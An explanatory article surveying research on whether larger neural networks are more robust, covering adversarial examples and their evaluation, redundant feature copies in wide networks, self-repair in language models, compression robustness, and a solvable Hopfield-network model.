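# Does making a neural network larger make it more robust? Redundant features, scaling and adversarial inputs

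## What robustness, size and redundancy mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Its adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, set how strongly each neuron acts on the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs for a collection of examples. A network that labels photographs very accurately may still mislabel one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Robustness is the degree to which a network's answers stay right when something disturbs the network or its input.

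Researchers have often observed that larger networks are harder to fool, and some have offered explanations. *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), a mathematical study of a simple memory network, gives one: all the stored examples "work together" to hold the right answer in place, so an attacker who pushes towards a single example has more to overcome as the number of examples grows. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compares ways of protecting a simplified model of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For the same loss in ordinary performance, adding capacity reduced the harm from attacks more than adversarial training or the other defenses did, though a larger model also needs more computation to run.

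The general argument has four links:

1. A larger network has spare capacity, meaning more neurons than it needs to fit its training data.
2. It uses the spare neurons to hold copies of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the output values of its neurons).
3. The copies steady the output, because when one copy errs the others outvote it.
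4. The steadiness holds even against an opponent who chooses the disturbance on purpose.

Feature redundancy means that several neurons or groups of neurons hold the same information, so some can fail without losing it. The argument that larger networks are more robust relies on this redundancy. Any one of the argument's four steps can be false even if the other three are true.

Whether a network has spare capacity depends on the task. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on handwritten digits. The networks could learn to classify the digits accurately with ordinary training, but when trained against strong attacks they gave every image the same label. Resisting attacks requires a more complicated boundary between the classes, so neurons that seem unused in ordinary classification may be needed when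 the network must also resist attacks.

Spare neurons do not have to become copies of one another. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found copies in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers, but only if training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and continued until the network made no errors on its training data. A network can also do the reverse, called superposition, and pack more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) show that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

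Redundant copies of a feature make an output more stable only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a hundred people measure a table with a hundred different rulers, the average is about ten times as accurate as one measurement. If they all use the same misprinted ruler, the average keeps that ruler's error. Doimo and colleagues found independent errors on ordinary test images, but an attacker's image may shift the feature itself, and therefore every copy.

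Larger models are not always more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other language models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model generally resisted attacks best, and one type of attack succeeded more often as model size increased.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Let $f$ be a classifier that gives the correct label $y$ to an input $x$. Then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ and the change $\delta$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. For images, researchers most often limit how much each pixel can change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes,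 the usual budget is 8/255 of the brightness range for every pixel.

In the best-known image case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The pattern's strength matched the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The classifier GoogLeNet had labelled the original photograph correctly. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

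Text has no brightness scale, so an attacker has to swap letters or words. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the hundredth birthday of the township of Soweto. The edit switched a news classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95%. Such edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on clean items and 85.7% on altered ones.

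Experimenters sometimes assume that the right answer stays the same after an input is altered. This is especially risky when whole words are swapped, since changing "good" to "bad" can reverse a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on the language model BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing. The assumption is safer for images, but it can still fail. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated from a small trial with people that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, so a model that judged those images as people do would be marked wrong.

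### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct answer. The attacker wants the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of all changes within the budget. Nobody can search this set exhaustively, so attackers approximate. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image, usually with a little random noise added, and computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any pixel that exceeds the budget to the limit, which is the "projection". It repeats this process, typically for about ten to a hundred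 steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will hardly do better. The experiment does not rule out rare points with higher loss that gradients fail to find.

The defender chooses the weights, knowing that the attacker will respond to them. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with a minimum outside and the attacker's maximum inside:

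$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs and their labels. A network that brought this value close to zero would be safe from every change in $S$, including changes that no known attack finds. Adversarial training is a practical way to approximate this goal. At each step, the trainer attacks the current batch of inputs using the current network, then adjusts the weights to give the right answers on the attacked versions. The attacks must be recomputed at each step because a change that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer do so. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the common recipe, with ten attack steps, makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

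### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. It depends on the attack as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and since no attack is perfect, every measured value is an upper bound on the true one.

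Many published defenses have looked good for this reason alone. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a classifier with output scores so extreme that the computed gradient was zero at almost every pixel, which left PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the classifier's answers. To make such failures rarer, they assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two improved versions of PGD, another gradient-based method, and one that only queries the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models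 the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has become the standard test for image classifiers; *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on it.

Papers on language models more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the wrong or forbidden output. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, count only the inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, because errors on other inputs might reflect a lack of ability instead. With that convention, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate, so the network with 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of about 48%.

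The choice of robustness measure matters when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose a larger model raises clean accuracy from 80% to 90%, but attacks still succeed on half of the inputs it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy rises from 40% to 45%, even though it resists attacks no better than the smaller model.

### Three kinds of disturbance

A neural network can be robust to random or natural changes in its input, to deliberate changes in its input, or to damage inside the network. People who argue from redundancy tend to conflate these three kinds of robustness.

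Natural change includes camera noise, blur, fog and snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure robustness to it as the average probability of a correct answer, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs. Robustness to an attacker depends instead on the worst change within the budget.

Small changes to a network's input can have a much larger effect in the worst case than on average. For example, a neuron might add up 100,000 input values, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, and every input might rise or fall by 0.007. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.02. But if an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes all add up, and the sum moves by 7. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that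 this effect, which grows with the number of inputs, is the main reason adversarial examples exist.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that training with random noise gave little protection against adversarial attacks. One digit classifier misread 89.4% of attacked images. Training with each of two types of random noise left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%, but that network was also wider, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240.

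Internal damage removes or corrupts a network's neurons or weights without changing the input. Engineers care about it because hardware fails. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) connects it to redundancy by noting that if some neurons can fail without affecting the result, the designer could have left them out. Removing neurons is therefore a natural test for redundant copies, and *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) applies it to image classifiers. Doimo and colleagues also silenced most of a 512-neuron layer, without retraining, and found that the remaining 100 or so neurons, chosen at random, could still classify nearly all the training images. They call such a group a clone.

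Experiments of this sort are good evidence that copies exist and that they protect a network when neurons are lost. They do not show whether copies also protect against deliberate attack, because an altered image reaches all the copies at once. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) provides more direct evidence. It reports a strong correlation between robustness and feature redundancy among adversarially trained image networks. The redundancy may cause the robustness, or adversarial training may produce both.

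### Three senses of size

Width is the number of neurons in a layer or, in image networks, the number of channels, each of which applies one filter across the whole picture. Depth is the number of layers. Parameter count is the total number of weights, and it grows faster with width than with depth. The smallest image network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 28 layers and 6 million parameters. Tripling its width raises the count to 53 million, because each neuron in a wider layer also receives connections from a wider layer below. Nearly tripling its depth, to 82 layers, raises the count to only 20 million. The argument from copies mainly concerns width, because adding layers gives a network more parameters but no extra neurons in each layer to hold duplicates.

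Studies of language models mostly report the parameter count alone, and that count depends on which parts of the model are included. When Howe and colleagues turned the smallest Pythia model into a classifier, they replaced its output layer, which covers a whole vocabulary, with a much smaller one. This reduced the count from 14 million to 7.6 million.

Larger models are also usually trained with more data and computation. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with ten times the parameters therefore takes ten times the computation to train on the same text. Developers who want the best result for their money usually enlarge the dataset as well, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that efficient adversarial training also requires the model and dataset to grow at roughly the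 same rate. A model with ten times the parameters is then trained on about ten times the data, using about a hundred times the computation, so comparing it with the smaller model doesn't show which of the three increases caused a difference in robustness.

The Pythia models avoid part of this difficulty because all of them, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The full difficulty returns in comparisons between families, since Qwen2.5, the other family that Howe and colleagues tested, trained on 18 trillion tokens, sixty times as many. Size made less difference to robustness within Qwen2.5 than within Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes and suspect that its huge training set, much of it written by larger models, is another cause.

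## How wide networks come to hold copies of features, and what the copies protect

Image classifiers often have far more parameters than training images. The networks studied in Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), have more than 10 million parameters, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Wider networks usually do better on new images, even though networks of this size can memorize images with random labels and one might expect a wider network to do worse by storing more chance details of the training set. Doimo and colleagues argue that beyond a certain width, extra neurons copy features the layer already holds, and that wider networks do better because the output averages over these copies.

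### Cutting random groups out of a layer

They tested the idea by silencing all but a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer, without retraining the network. The network combines the activations of this layer to score the classes. They tried 500 random groups of each size. One network, which judged whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, had 512 neurons in this layer. The network for CIFAR-10 also had 512, and the one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, had 1,024.

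Some errors would remain at any width. Doimo and colleagues estimated this floor, $E_\infty$, by combining 20 of the widest networks, and measured how far the error $E(w)$ of a group of $w$ neurons lay above it. Beyond a critical group size they found

$$E(w) - E_\infty \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}$$

Quadrupling the size of a group halves its excess error, just as quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the uncertainty of their average. The critical size was about 50 neurons for the digits, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Below that size, the error fell faster because each new neuron still added information that the group lacked. Above it, a random group did about as well as a complete network of the same width.

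The square-root rule would be thin evidence by itself. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found a different rate, one over the width, in networks trained without weight decay. But Doimo and colleagues also measured the groups in three more direct ways, and the results are what they call the signatures of redundancy:

- A group above the critical size correctly classifies nearly all the training images without help from the rest of the layer.
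- A linear formula can reconstruct the activations of the whole layer from those of the group, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the formula accounts for) close to 1.
- The small errors that remain in the reconstruction are almost uncorrelated with one another, as random noise would be. In smaller groups they are larger and correlated, because they contain real features that the group is missing.

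A clone is a group with these properties. The group as a whole holds the layer's information, so no single neuron in it needs a copy elsewhere. Dividing each layer's width by the critical size gives room for about ten separate clones in the digit network and about five in each of the other two. The layers have this room because the images vary in few independent ways by the last hidden layer (about 2 for the digits, 12 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for CIFAR-100).

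### When clones form

Width alone is not enough to produce clones. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network without weight decay, the errors of different groups stayed strongly correlated throughout training, and the excess error no longer followed the square-root rule. They do not derive the effect of weight decay from theory, but arithmetic suggests one reason. The penalty grows with the square of each weight. If the output relies on one neuron with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1. If it relies on ten copies with weights of 0.1, the penalty is ten times 0.01, or 0.1. Weight decay therefore favors outputs that rely on many similar neurons.

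For clones to form, the network must also stop making errors on its training data. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between the groups' errors fell gradually until about the 160th pass through the training images, when the whole network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 passes, random groups of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero error. If training had stopped early, the groups would not have become independent or counted as clones.

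Even a very wide network can lack copies if it does not meet this condition. Doimo and colleagues trained a widened ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Its last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the usual number. The network still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had none of the signatures of redundancy. Even 4,096 of the layer's neurons could not reconstruct the rest. A layer of this width would be very large for CIFAR-10, but it is too narrow to hold ImageNet's features twice. Language models do not meet the condition either, since no model can predict every next word of its training text, so evidence of redundancy in them has to come from other experiments.

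Widening only the last hidden layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network did not lower the network's test error in experiments by Doimo and colleagues. Redundancy appeared when they instead kept the last layer fixed and widened the layers before it. Clones therefore depend on the capacity of the whole network, and they all receive their input through the same earlier layers.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

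Suppose $k$ copies estimate the same quantity. The error of each has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two copies have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\, r s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

| Number of copies | Variance if $r = 0$ | Variance if $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.20\,s^2$ | $0.60\,s^2$ |
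| 100 | $0.01\,s^2$ | $0.505\,s^2$ |

If the copies' errors are independent, averaging five copies reduces the variance to a fifth, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a hundredth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five copies to a hundred reduces the variance only a little further, and it stays above half its original value however many copies are added.

Now suppose an attacker alters the input so that every copy's estimate shifts by the same amount $b$. If the true value is $\mu$ and copy $i$ has error $e_i$, the average becomes

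$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mu + e_i + b) = \mu + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i + b$$

The central weakness of the argument from redundancy is that the average shifts by $b$ however many copies there are, just as averaging more measurements from a misprinted ruler doesn't remove the ruler's error.

Copies can even make an attack more reliable. Suppose a network estimates a feature whose true value is 1 and answers correctly when the estimate is above zero. Each copy of the feature has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single copy is right 84% of the time, and the average of a hundred copies is almost always right. If an attack lowers every estimate by 0.5, the single copy is right 69% of the time and the average is still almost always right. If the attack lowers every estimate by 1.5, the single copy is still right 31% of the time, because its random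 error sometimes offsets the attack, but the average is almost never right. Averaging removes most of the random error, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the attack lowers the estimates by more than 1.

The size of the push depends on how similarly the copies react to the input. For small changes, each copy's reaction is roughly linear, and its gradient gives the direction in which the input affects it most. Let every gradient have length $g$, let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between any two of them, and let the attacker's change have length at most $\varepsilon$. The largest possible shift of the average is then

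$$\varepsilon g\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{k}}$$

If the gradients of a hundred copies are unrelated ($c = 0$), the attacker can shift the average only a tenth as far as a single copy, but if the gradients are identical ($c = 1$), the copies give no protection. Redundancy could therefore help against an attacker, but only if the copies rely on different aspects of the image.

The clones in these networks probably do not differ in this way, since they share all their earlier layers and any one of them can be used to reconstruct the others almost perfectly. Doimo and colleagues suggest that having several independent representations is "a fair proxy of model quality and robustness", but they did not attack any of their networks, and their experiments support the claim only for errors on ordinary images.

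### Near-duplicate feature maps in adversarially trained networks

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* reports a correlation between robustness and redundancy, measuring redundancy by counting near-identical feature maps. A feature map is the grid of values that one of a network's channels produces from an image. The researchers compared the active maps in a layer by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two maps have the same pattern apart from overall strength. They grouped maps with a similarity above 0.95 and counted every map in a group of two or more as redundant.

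On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, adversarially trained networks had more redundant feature maps than ordinary ones, and the difference was clearest in the networks with the most capacity. Among the ordinary networks, wide ones had more redundant maps than narrow ones.

The duplicates may be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the cause of the robustness. The training may force a network to give up fine textures, which an attacker can easily alter, and to rely on a few simple properties such as color. With fewer distinct properties to represent, more channels would duplicate each other. The researchers lean towards this kind of interpretation and regard the duplicates as a loss of effective capacity, which might partly explain why adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images.

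Another of their experiments shows that duplicates are not sufficient for robustness. They took an adversarially trained network and retrained only its last layer on clean images, which left the feature maps and their duplicates unchanged. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with a large perturbation budget, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while robust accuracy fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. For networks trained with the smallest budget, robust accuracy hardly changed. The earlier layers evidently contained both robust and non-robust information, and much of the network's robustness came from a last layer that relied on the robust information.

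The similarity measure may also overcount duplicates. Adversarially trained networks have more feature maps that are active almost everywhere in every image. Two maps with positive values throughout have a high cosine similarity even when their variations are unrelated. For example, if each map's standard deviation is a fifth of its mean, two unrelated maps have a similarity of about 0.96, enough to count as redundant. A better test of whether duplicates affect robustness would add or remove them while holding the training method fixed, and then attack the network.

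### Self-repair in language models

In language models, researchers look for redundancy by removing a component and seeing how the others change. These models consist of attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word's information separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. All the components add their outputs to a running sum, and the model converts the final sum into logits, the scores of the possible next tokens. To remove, or ablate, a component, researchers replace its output with zeros or with its output on an unrelated text. If nothing else changed, the logit of the right answer would fall by exactly the component's contribution.

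Removing a layer from a network often lowers the score of its answer by much less than the layer contributed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

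The model had trained without dropout, a method that switches off random neurons so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them, so dropout can't explain the effect. McGrath and colleagues found the effect puzzling because it protects against damage that never occurs in normal use. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work without them.

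Later work made the repair look less like a set of backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. They found self-repair in every family, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the answer's score rose after the removal.

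Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, a step that divides the running sum by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything left, including the support for the right answer, without any other component taking over the missing head's work.

More of the repair came from a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Someone who knew only the head's own contribution would conclude that something had repaired 0.7 of the damage.

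Rushing and Nanda also discuss a hypothesis in which the redundancy is real. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If someone removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. In one well-studied task, heads that researchers had labelled as backups began doing the main heads' work when given the main heads' input. Other kinds of heads do not seem to have such replacements.

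*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measures self-repair in an image model and compares removing a block of layers with making a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not just on the size of the change.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that opposition already present in the intact model accounts for self-repair. They gave four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. They found one neuron that carried the verdict in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two in each of the other three models. Setting these neurons to the values they would have had for the opposite statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the models' total preference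 for the right verdict.

To see how the later parts of the model respond, they changed the value of the key neurons in steps. The variable $\lambda$ describes the signal that remains: 1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. A backup that switches on in an emergency would do nothing until the signal became weak enough. A component that always opposes the key neurons would respond in proportion from the start. Ahmad and colleagues found the proportional response. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

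$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the key neurons, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly they influence the component. A component with a negative slope counteracts the key neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the response range. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response here, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

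The evidence covers one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their outputs favor or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere in the models. But within this task, the result is hard to reconcile with many equal copies, because changing one of a hundred equal copies would remove about 1% of the preference, not half. The experimenters did not test whether a small change to the input could move these neurons as far as they had moved them directly.

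If repair comes from opposition, larger models won't necessarily repair themselves more. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and every model almost always preferred it. They removed attention heads that retrieve the name until the heads' own contribution fell by 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the rest of the network compensated for the whole loss. In the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were not recovered.

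Much of the difference came from attention heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to give. In the smallest model they normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the right name's lead over the wrong one. In the largest they subtracted 0.2 logits, or about 5%. These heads can offset damage by subtracting less, so the largest model had less to recover this way. Other heads still helped in the largest model, and preventing the most responsive ones from adjusting made the damage worse by about 0.3 logits. In that model, 34 heads supplied most of the response, compared with a single head in the model with 1 billion parameters.

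Gupta and colleagues matched the damage across models, so these results do not show that a large model is harmed more by losing a given number of heads. A model that divides a task among many heads, each of which matters little, gains no advantage from doing so in this comparison. The researchers identified 389 heads that retrieve names in the largest model and 98 in the smallest. The experiment measures how well the rest of the network compensates after a loss, which is only one way redundancy could protect it.

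### Whether larger models survive compression better

Engineers deliberately damage networks to reduce the memory and computation they need. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole components. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If larger networks hold more copies of each feature, pruning and quantization should harm them less. Redundancy helps especially with rounding, because the rounding errors of different weights are often nearly independent and tend to cancel.

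Li, Wallace and colleagues reported in *Train Big, Then Compress* (2020) that large language models withstood pruning and quantization better than small ones. A heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one. Zhao (2020) wrote in *Train Large, Then Compress*, a news report on the work, that the researchers had trained versions of RoBERTa of different sizes for the same length of time before compressing them. AIhub's *speeding up transformer training and inference by increasing model size* (2020), a summary by the researchers, left open why larger models compress better.

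Their design leaves open an explanation unrelated to copies, that larger models tolerate rounding better because they get through fewer examples in the same training time. Several later studies found that longer training makes models more sensitive to rounding. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) separates the effects of model size and training text. The extra loss from 4-bit rounding fell by 34% on average as models grew from 74 million to 594 million parameters, but rose as the amount of training text grew. Developers usually increase both together, so the added training can cancel some or all of the benefit of size in practice.

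The amount of text may not be the cause either. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) follows publicly available models through training and finds that the damage from rounding increases abruptly when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is lowered towards the end. This happened regardless of how much text the models had been trained on. Two models of different sizes can therefore tolerate rounding differently because of their training schedules.

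Other recent results also favor larger models, with qualifications. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that larger models can match their full-precision performance with fewer bits. Like the study of 4-bit rounding, it uses quantization-aware training, in which the model's weights are rounded during training so that it can adapt to the errors. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well an existing model tolerates unexpected damage. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) rounds finished Qwen3 models and finds that accuracy after rounding rises with model size at most bit-widths. But larger models are also more accurate before rounding, so they could remain more accurate afterward even if they lost just as much accuracy as smaller ones.

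In some comparisons, larger models repaired less of the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also reports that when Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-retrieving heads to 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. When they removed half of all the heads at random, size had no consistent effect. When they kept only the random selections that included the most important heads, larger models again repaired less.

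*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) tests width most directly. It doubles the width of a standard language model but keeps its depth at 24 layers, raising the parameter count from 194 million to 730 million. The wider model was more accurate at full precision, with an average score of 0.484 against 0.452, but lost more when quantized. For pruning, *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) found no consistent pattern across model families and sizes. One Qwen model improved slightly after losing 10% of its parameters but was clearly worse after losing 30%.

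Rounding can harm a network with plenty of spare capacity, partly because a few values are unusually large. The available rounded values have to cover the whole range, so if one weight is ten times as large as the rest, the steps between rounded values become ten times as wide, and all the other weights that share its scale lose precision. The usual remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Both studies of scaling laws that varied the group size found that smaller groups reduced the damage.

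### Weights without a backup

Some weights have no substitute. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could destroy a language model's ability to produce text. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, rose about a thousandfold, and it did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

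Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B (from 9.59 to 42,024), so the larger model was no more robust by this measure. The larger model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions held up better, falling from 73.3% to 60.5%, while the smaller model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Perplexity also rose drastically in three other models.

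Even larger models can fail in a similar way. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that each of 21 language models had a very small set of neurons whose loss was catastrophic. In a model with 72 billion parameters, silencing 3 of more than 1.1 billion neurons was enough to cause this failure. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studies models that send each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks, called experts, and similarly reports that an extremely small number of these experts play a pivotal role.

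Deleting weights is not an attack through the input, but these experiments show that a network can have spare capacity in most places and none in a few. Random removal, which Doimo and colleagues used to find clones, is a poor way to find those few places, just as random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples.

Critical weights tend to be large, but not all large weights are critical. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest weights in five other models, they saw no measurable effect. In OLMo-1B, where the critical weights are known, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples, which suggests that the spikes are part of the model's basic operation rather than a response to particular content. Common pruning methods remove the smallest weights first, so they tend to spare the critical ones. Earlier work that Subramanian and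 colleagues cite found that pretrained language models could lose 30% to 50% of their weights this way without retraining.

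## A solvable model in which more stored patterns resist attack

In *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting*, Robin Thériault and Daniele Tantari use a memory network to explain why larger networks are often more robust. The network is simple enough for them to calculate how large an attack it can withstand.

### An associative memory

A Hopfield network is a model of associative memory. It stores patterns, and when it is given a damaged version of one, it restores the original. Each pattern is a list of $N$ entries that are either +1 or −1, like the pixels of a black-and-white image. The overlap of two patterns is the average product of their corresponding entries. It is 1 if the patterns are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, because unrelated patterns agree in about half their entries.

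The network assigns an energy to every possible pattern, and the energy is low near the stored ones. To restore a damaged pattern, the network changes one entry at a time in whichever direction lowers the energy, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of the nearest valley. If $m_a$ is the overlap between the current pattern and stored pattern $a$, and there are $M$ stored patterns, the energy is (apart from a correction for repeated entries)

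$$E = -N\sum_{a=1}^{M} m_a^{\,p}$$

The power $p$ is the interaction order, the number of entries that each interaction links. The original Hopfield network has $p = 2$ and can reliably store only about $0.14N$ random patterns. Dense Hopfield networks have $p \geq 3$, and their capacity grows as $N^{p-1}$. A higher power increases capacity because it exaggerates differences in overlap. If the current pattern has an overlap of 0.9 with one stored pattern and 0.3 with another, the first contributes 9 times as much to the energy when $p = 2$ and 81 times as much when $p = 4$.

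### One hidden pattern and many noisy examples

The model has two such networks, called the teacher and the student. The teacher has one hidden pattern and generates $M$ noisy examples of it. The student stores all the examples and adjusts a pattern of its own to try to recover the hidden one. The stored examples act as the student's weights because they determine its energy, and the pattern it adjusts corresponds to the input of an ordinary network.

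In their simulations of attacks, Thériault and Tantari gave the teacher an interaction order of 2 and the student a higher, even one. They also made the examples so noisy that each had almost no overlap with the hidden pattern. Each pattern had 1,024 entries. A random pattern of that length matches the hidden one in 50% of its entries, with a typical deviation of 1.6 percentage points. For the teacher's examples, the typical deviation was about 2.4 points. One example therefore gives very little information about the hidden pattern, but the small excess adds up over many examples. Examples that match in fewer than half of their entries also help, because an even power makes a negative overlap count as much as a positive one.

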